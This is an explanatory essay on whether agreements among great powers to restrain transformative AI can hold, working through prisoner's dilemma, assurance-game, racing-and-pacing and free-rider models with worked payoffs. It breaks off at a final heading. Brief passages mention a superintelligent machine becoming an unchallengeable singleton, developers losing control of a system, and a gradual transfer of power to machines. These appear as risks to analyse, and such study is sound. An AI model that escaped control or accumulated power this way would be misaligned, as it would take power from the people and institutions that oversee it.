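# Stability of international cooperation among several great powers with transformative AI

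## Great powers, transformative AI and what makes an agreement hold

International cooperation is stable when agreements between states tend to last even as their members' interests or circumstances change. Stability is an old problem in arms control and trade, and AI raises it in a new form. If several powerful states each had AI that could transform its economy and armed forces, would their agreements to limit that AI or share its benefits survive?

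Transformative AI is AI that changes economic output and the power of states on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, takes that comparison from Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, but prefers to define the term more loosely, as AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He argues that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, and that a definition reserved for the largest effects may lead researchers to miss their beginnings. But the looser definition doesn't specify how radical the changes must be, while the industrial revolution provides a point of comparison. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would surely count as transformative, but AI could transform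 economies and armies without reaching that level.

A great power is a state with enough economic and military strength to refuse what others demand. A world with no authority above its great powers is bipolar if there are two of them and multipolar if there are three or more.

### Why the agreement has to enforce itself

No authority can force a great power to keep an agreement in the way that a domestic court can force a company to pay for breaking a contract. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it has no police. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto these measures, including those aimed at itself. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its support for armed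 rebels in Nicaragua. The US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal upheld most of the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the ruling void.

Dafoe concludes that customary law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through long practice, is unlikely to matter much for cooperation on AI among great powers while they recognise no international judiciary. They can instead make a self-enforcing agreement, which each party prefers to keep, given what the others do, even without an outside enforcer.

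Treaties and agencies are still useful under such an agreement. An agency can define what counts as a breach and look for breaches. In one model that Dafoe lists, based on the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency would also rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. But states would impose them only if it suited them. Dafoe's more ambitious models give the agency its own means of enforcement, or even control of the dangerous technology. He leaves open whether great powers would ever give an agency that much power.

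In game theory, defection means breaking an agreement one has joined, openly or in secret. A state defects if it trains a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, or if it announces that it will ignore the agreed limit from now on. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or payments without contributing. If the United States and China both slowed down for the sake of safety, a third power would also be safer without slowing down itself, and could use the time to catch up.

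The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on the next period relative to the present one. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 treats a benefit of 10 next year as worth 9 today, and the same benefit in two years as worth 8.1. At 0.5 the figures are 5 and 2.5. Cheating tends to bring benefits at once and cooperation over time, so a government with a low discount factor is a poor partner. An approaching election can lower the discount factor. The belief that a rival will soon be too far ahead to catch can also lower it, because the later rewards of cooperation may then never arrive.

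### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how an agreement breaks down. Suppose powers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint (slowing or limiting AI development for safety) and racing (developing AI as fast as possible). Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
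| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward for mutual restraint (R), the 1 the punishment when both race (P), and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S), which goes to a power that holds back alone. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. A treaty that leaves these payoffs unchanged does not help, since each signatory still gains by breaking it. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S (here 6 against 5), so steady restraint gives each power more per round than the 2.5 it would average if the two took turns exploiting each other.

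The temptation might be so large because the states are in a technology race, which Dafoe defines by its large gains from relative advantage. A state in such a race is under pressure to give up other things it values, including safety, to improve its odds of coming out ahead.

But the temptation may be smaller than it looks, because a power that raced ahead alone might build a system it could not control and suffer the damage along with everyone else. Suppose this prospect lowers the temptation payoff from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The game is then an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them may leave to chase a hare.

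| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and better to race if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint holds once both powers expect it, but so does mutual racing.

Whether A should hold back depends on p, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should hold back only if p is above one half. Now suppose that a power racing alone would gain lasting dominance, and the payoff for holding back alone falls to −3. Restraint is then worth 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, and A should hold back only if p is above 0.8. Both powers still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but each will race if it sees a one-in-four chance that the other is racing.

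What an agreement has to do depends on which payoff table is closer to the truth. In an assurance game, it mainly has to give states confidence that their rivals will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating less attractive through penalties, payments or, if states value future payoffs enough, the prospect of dealing with the same rival again.

Specialists disagree about the payoffs. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks. In it, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow to include catastrophic accidents,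 misuse or war. If he is right, racing has a low payoff and the assurance game is the better model. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a drawn-out period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might steady relations. On her view, restraint may not deserve its payoff of 3 if it prolongs the uncertainty.

Karl Mueller adds, in the same collection, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. The payoffs in the tables are then beliefs, which may differ between the two sides. One government's belief that it is in a prisoner's dilemma is enough to prevent restraint by both. Suppose A believes this, while B believes it is in an assurance game. A races whatever B does. If B understands A, it races too, because it then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

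Dafoe offers six conjectures about when cooperation on transformative AI is more likely, and several correspond directly to payoffs. A strong shared interest in success widens the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation (3) and mutual defection (1). Weak incentives to defect lower the payoff for cheating a cooperator (5). The payoff for being cheated (0) rises when being cheated carries little risk, for example because a cheat would need a long time to gain an advantage from the breach. The other conditions are a trusting relationship, a shared definition of compliance, and breaches that others can verify quickly. Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on incentives, exposure to cheating, verification and the definition of compliance, though he hoped that technical work might improve verification and reduce exposure. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if the parties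 came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival, and about trust, because he thought relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative for an arms race. His view on trust has held up poorly. By 2025 the RAND and Perry World House editors took intensifying strategic competition between the United States and China as their starting point.

### One power or several

These questions draw on an older contrast between a world with one dominant decision-maker and a world with several. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the first a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would all qualify.

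Bostrom argues for a singleton because some coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, may have no solution while many independent agencies exist at the top level. His argument against one is that it might be bad. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, and more successful societies provide a model for reform. None of these correctives would work inside a bad singleton. Trying to create a singleton by force would also be dangerous if other powers could resist. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

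Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader than domination by one power. He allows that a singleton could arise from the spread of a self-enforcing moral code that requires its adherents to favour one another. If enough agents accept the code, and if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, the remaining agents may benefit from accepting it too. By that standard, a lasting and sufficiently far-reaching agreement among great powers would be a kind of singleton, even if none of them had conquered the others. The disagreement between those who expect one dominant power and those who hope for a durable multipolar order is largely about whether such an agreement could hold.

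Dafoe turned the contrast into a research programme. He directed readers to the chapters of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios and on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one power to dominate all others. Whether AI could confer such a lead remains disputed. Dafoe also asked which norms, treaties or institutions might prevent an AI race or end one already under way. He suggested that a cooperating multipolar world might be able to provide safety, but that safety might also require a concentration of power.

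### How many powers are at the frontier in late 2026

Much of this discussion assumes more AI powers than exist today. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge in an index. In version 5, of 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 from the American company Anthropic led with 58, a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest Chinese score in the announcement was 46, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading American score has since risen to 65, for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

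Europe is further back. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports a score of 38 for the French company Mistral's Large 4, the best result from outside the United States and China. That score comes from an earlier version of the index, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Large 4 would probably score 32 or lower on the new version, because it trailed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai on the old one, and the leading models from those two companies scored only 32 on the new one.

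I think most careful readers would say the 12-point gap between the American and Chinese leaders is less significant than it looks, because the measure changed.

On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The gap grew to 12 points when the company changed the tests and based 60% of the index on private test sets or held-out answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counts as open-weights ahead of its release, still led one of the nine evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard exam questions, it scored 37%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

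Popular votes show a narrower gap. On the website Arena, people compare anonymous answers from two models and pick the better one. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives ratings for the last week of November of 1527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 1488 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model, in 22nd place. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. These votes measure taste more than ability, as IT之家 warns. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in March and judged the gap effectively closed. That judgment is still defensible based on the Arena votes, but it is hard to reconcile with the October index.

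By either measure there are two AI powers, the United States at the frontier and China near it. The world of late 2026 is therefore closer to bipolar than multipolar in AI.

States also matter for reasons other than how their models rank. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country (a rough guide, since data centres differ enormously in size). But one company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest layers of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of their memory. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer energy and large state investment funds. Apart from the United States, none of these is a great power, but several could delay or speed up a great power's AI development.

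Russia, by contrast, has nuclear weapons but no AI model near the top of the rankings. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If so, Russia and the other nuclear states can still refuse an agreement, and one that needs their consent has more than two parties, however their models rank.

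Most models of an AI race nonetheless have two players, whom readers take to be the United States and China. The RAND and Perry World House collection also focuses on these two countries, and its editors point to a separate article that distinguishes five races between them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* calls them "the two leading hubs for AI development". RAND's *Stability*, a short statement of a research programme on preventing great-power conflict over advanced AI, is slightly broader and covers crises "including but not limited to" those between Washington and Beijing. Two players is a reasonable simplification of the current frontier, but it leaves out the suppliers, the other nuclear states and any power that catches up later.

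## When two rivals gain from restraint

If two powers face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and choose only once, both will race. But governments choose again every year, and each can base its choice on what the other did last time. A power considering cheating then has to weigh this year's gain against its rival's response in every later year.

### Facing the same rival again

Suppose both powers follow the rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: hold back as long as the other side has held back, and race forever after any breach. If both keep to it, each gets the reward R in every period. With a discount factor of δ, that stream is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A power that cheats gets the temptation payoff T once and the punishment payoff P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

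R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values cooperation at 30 and cheating at 14, so it keeps the agreement. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the government cheats.

The condition shows only that cooperation is possible. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the two powers are, because neither gains by holding back alone. The calculation also requires that each side sees a breach by the next period and that nobody knows in advance when the game will end. If both knew which period was the last, they would race in it because there would be no future cooperation to lose. Restraint in the period before would then earn no reward, so they would race in that period too, and by the same reasoning in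 every earlier one.

Transformative AI could make the condition harder to meet by ending the rivalry early. Suppose that in each period there is a chance q that one side wins for good, and that today's choices affect neither who wins nor what each side gets afterwards. Today's choices then affect the next period's payoffs only with probability 1 − q, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it is 0.45, and cooperation fails even though the government is as patient as before. With these payoffs, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 can tolerate a q of up to about 0.44.

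That is probably too generous, because cheating may improve a power's odds of winning. If this raised the temptation payoff from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the same government could tolerate a q of only about 0.17.

### Pacing and racing under a shared danger

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centres on a disaster that hits both sides, which the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out. The two economists wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and they ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

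Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the level they have reached is the safety threshold. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may strike at any time. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. Even if both firms pause, existing systems stay risky until safety catches up.

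A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β, with α larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at rate α − β.

Now put the two firms level with each other, exactly at the safety threshold. If they both pace, advancing at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. If they both race, profits grow faster but the frontier leaves safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of that race as an effective hazard, λ: the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth with the true, possibly rising, rate. With a discount rate of r, and current profit set at 1, the two plans are worth

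- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the yearly profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04 a year, the cutoff is 2% a year, or roughly an 18% chance of disaster over a decade. With a discount rate of 5%, pacing is worth 33 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 50 times current yearly profit if the yearly risk is 1%, and 25 times if it is 3%.

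This cutoff separates the cases where the firms can pace from those where they cannot. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. The last column of the table assumes α = 0.10 and β = 0.06. The equilibria are those in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Example, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 2% |
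| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 2% to 5% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 5% |

In the middle range, racing can last even though both firms would be better off pacing. If one firm slows down alone from a tie, its rival still pushes the frontier past the safety threshold, so the slower firm faces the same danger with lower profits.

A firm with a small lead has slightly more influence, because it can hold the frontier at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. But the rival does not slow down in return, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 5% a year in the example, compared with only 2% in a joint slowdown. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, such a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level and then racing. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown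 would be worth about 0.37. The middle range is thus an assurance game, in which slowing is better than racing only if the rival can be expected to pace too.

Surprisingly, fiercer rivalry lowers the risk at which a joint slowdown becomes worthwhile. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09 while α stays at 0.10, the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 0.5% and the upper one stays at 5%. Fierce rivals gain very little from advancing side by side, since each one's progress cancels most of the other's, so even a small risk outweighs that gain. But neither has any more reason than before to slow down alone.

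Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises gradually enough with distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. An agreement to pace also has to come early. If safety is already far behind, the leader races forever, even against a rival willing to pace, because waiting for safety would take too long and the existing systems would be dangerous in the meantime.

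The grim trigger, a threat to race forever after any departure from pacing, can also sustain permanent pacing here. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, it works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This requires no separate test like the 0.5 threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's speed at once, and a firm that cheats has no time to gain before its rival responds.

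### When progress is hidden

That changes if firms can hide what they have built. In a second version of the model, a new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, the lead equals six months of full-speed development. The firm that switched keeps this lead even if the rival races from then on.

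When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. When it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a secret race is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival suspects nothing. Between the two, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can last only if the lag is at most a limit L*. With the values used above and a hazard that is constant once the frontier is past the safety threshold, the formula gives the following limits.

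| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 1.1 years |
| 2.5% | 5.6 years |
| 3% | 11.8 years |

These limits are long only because profits in the example grow at a few per cent a year. If growth, discounting and risk all ran ten times as fast, each limit would be a tenth as long, or about six weeks in the first row. The more useful result is that the limit shrinks quickly as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff, so rivals who barely prefer joint restraint need to see each other's work almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag they consider, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

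Distrust can also prevent restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

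At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting. Each firm is then tempted to let the other stop first and to follow only after seeing proof. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough that a firm that stops can count on a prompt response. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two rivals worse off.

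The players in both papers are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in footnotes that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. There are reasons to think restraint would be easier for states. In a disaster, the firms lose only their future profits, and the economists note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took society's losses into account, as a government presumably does to some degree.

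However, no firm in either model can conquer the other or shut it out permanently. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it still earns something. A state might fear that it would lose its independence if it fell behind, and most writers on an AI race between states have these stakes in mind.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, deal with that prize directly. Their paper is a preprint of May 2026 that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. They adapt a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers trade safety for speed. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and four variables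 set their payoffs:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, with 0 for parity.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where losing a safe race costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is the harm that a catastrophe does to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
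- Technological uncertainty (σ) is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ behaves more like luck: the higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed helps.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state that raced wins, and no chance if a state that paused wins. They defend the 15% with surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys make 15% a reasonable assumption to explore, but nobody has measured it.

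The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, either mutual pausing or mutual racing can last, as in the assurance game. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the threshold for these worlds. The table shows how high the cost of catastrophe must be to reach it at parity, for the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

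| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause can last if C is at least | A state pauses even against a racer if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the winner takes everything. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values they are in Trust, where each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pause. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. At C = 5, a 20% chance is enough. This may be the most encouraging result in the model, because a government that thinks a catastrophe would be very bad needs far less confidence in its rival.

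Now suppose one state leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The weaker state may therefore be the greater threat to an agreement between unequal powers, because it has less to lose by racing.

Lowering the risk from 15% to 1% raises the lower threshold in the first row only from 1.6 to 3.8. The increase is small because the formulas make the speed gained by racing proportional to the safety given up, so a nearly safe race is hardly faster than a pause. This assumption is questionable, since people who favour racing typically believe that speed is valuable and the extra risk small. If racing kept its full speed advantage at a risk of 1%, the threshold would be about 38.

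A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, safe development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. Two states that both pause still have even odds of winning safely, so each expects a payoff of at least one half. The model therefore doesn't show whether states would accept a ban that kept the prize from both of them.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. The evidence is weaker for governments than for the public. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and governments don't necessarily share voters' worries. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that modelling a single choice by two unified states leaves out much, including election cycles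 and the possibility that the loser keeps building after the winner has finished.

### Does racing dominate?

Many proponents of racing believe that the prize is reason enough to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have complete dominance over those without it. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him as calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

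RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) offers a more cautious model, in which two identical countries choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate and can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave together. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

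So even here, racing does not dominate under all conditions. In their basic model, exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so the two countries cannot agree that neither will. Root (2026), another RAND author, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military advantage superintelligence would bring is a reason not to race for it. The paper grants that this advantage would be decisive for the first owner, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that sees such a project under way then has reason to attack it before completion, since afterwards the rival's nuclear deterrent might be worthless. An advantage that large would also require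 a very sudden leap in capability, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of the system. And the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could use it at home too, so winning the race could end a democracy's constitutional government.

In one analysis, the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The illustrative payoffs to a state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for racing against a rival that also races, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

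One example shows that the decision to race depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be just as bad for the United States as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would then build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

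But suppose the United States also values winning for its own sake, counting victory as 0.1 and ruin as −1. Building is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1, or −0.01, while holding back under the agreement is worth −0.05, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10% risk of ruin leaves out war and the seizure of power at home. If these raised the total risk to 20%, building would be worth −0.12 and restraint would again be the better choice. Their argument is strong against people who want to race purely out of fear, but much weaker against a government that wants supremacy and thinks the risks are modest.

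In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the value of winning the race. They begin with the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then change the payoffs one argument at a time, cautioning that only the order of the numbers matters.

The argument for lowering the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 is that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only one of them. Preventive war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines would remain, and laws and institutions cannot adapt to these at the speed of a race. Much safety research would also lose its value, because there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop. The lower payoff doesn't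 change the best choice in a single round, since racing still gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In a repeated game, taking the numbers at face value, it lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.33, because the punishment for cheating is now worse.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They argue that no single advance may be enough, and that a power might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. A lead of that size would be hard to keep when rivals can steal the trained models or sabotage the data centres. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint. They say that racing therefore no longer dominates, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races.

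The game therefore becomes a trust dilemma only with the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The stated reason for the increase is that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers and perhaps the risk of war. This is the weakest step because the payoff includes some of the benefits that a working agreement would have to produce, so someone who doubts that the powers can cooperate has no reason to accept the 5.

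The same result can be reached with fewer assumptions. As in the earlier assurance game, the risk of losing control should lower the payoff for racing alone, here to less than 3. If a lead in AI does not bring domination, holding back alone is less disastrous than a payoff of 0 suggests. If that payoff also rises above 1, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the case where a rival is certain to race, which they consider unrealistic. They argue that no power is bound to race, and that a government that starts racing because it expects its rival to may cause the race it feared. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many models that anyone could download. A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still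 ask how a government would know that its rival was holding back.

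## Free-riding when there are more than two powers

If one of five powers breaks an agreement, the other four may still gain by keeping to its limits, and a power that expects them to do so has a reason never to join. Such free-riding is rare between two rivals, because their agreement ends when either breaks it, but it may be the main obstacle to an agreement among several powers.

### Who signs and who stays out

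Economists first worked out this free-riding problem for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do without one. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument, which applies equally well to great powers.

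Each power either holds back or races. A power that holds back loses c and gives every power, itself included, a benefit b. If k powers hold back, each of them gets kb − c, and each power that races gets kb. Since c is larger than b, no power gains by holding back alone.

The powers first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group, and Barrett assumes they keep their word. Holding back is worthwhile for k signatories only if kb ≥ c, and the stable coalition has the smallest number of members that meets this condition.

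With five powers, b = 1 and c = 2.5, two signatories would get −0.5 each by holding back, so they would race like everyone else and all five would get 0. Three signatories get 0.5 each. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would then start racing and the leaver would get 0. The two outsiders get 3 each. Neither wants to join, because a fourth member would get only 1.5. Full cooperation would give each of the five powers 2.5.

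Each of the five powers would like to be one of the two that don't sign, but if too few sign, there is no treaty to free-ride on. Barrett compares the decision to sign to a game of chicken. If the powers announce their decisions one after another, the first two refuse and the last three sign, so a government gains by refusing early and convincingly.

Free-riding can't happen with only two powers. If joint restraint would leave both better off, both have to sign, because neither would hold back alone. With three powers, if c is 1.5, two signatories are enough to make joint restraint worthwhile for them, and the third can free-ride.

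The table shows what happens among five powers as restraint becomes more expensive, with b still at 1.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Powers that sign | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all five held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All five sign only in the last row, where cooperation brings the smallest gains. When restraint requires little sacrifice, a few signatories are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and the rest can stay out. Barrett therefore expects treaties to fall furthest short where the world would gain most from them.

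Repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem for five powers, however patient they are. Under the grim trigger, a breach starts an endless race that leaves all of them with 0. They would all do better to forgive the cheat and return to 2.5 each, and a cheat can foresee this. Barrett considers a milder punishment, in which the cheat holds back for one round while the others race. The others get 1 each in that round, less than the 2.5 they would get by forgiving the cheat at once, so this threat isn't credible either. In the two-power prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the punisher gets 5 while the cheat makes amends, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The general condition for full cooperation is that the number of powers is at most (b + c)/b. In the five-power example this limit is 3.5, so three powers could sustain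 full cooperation but four could not.

Barrett also concludes that getting powers to join a treaty is harder than getting them to comply with it. The worst thing a signatory can do is behave as if it had never signed, so threats strong enough to stop a power from leaving are also strong enough to stop it from cheating. This argument assumes that the other powers can detect cheating, but they could easily miss secret AI development.

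The size of the stable coalition depends on the model. In *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), countries choose how much to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. If the countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred. Other economists have found larger stable coalitions under different cost assumptions, or when a departure would delay the next long-term agreement. The figure of three in the example is therefore only an illustration, but the free-rider's advantage behind it is much more general.

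### Making outsiders pay

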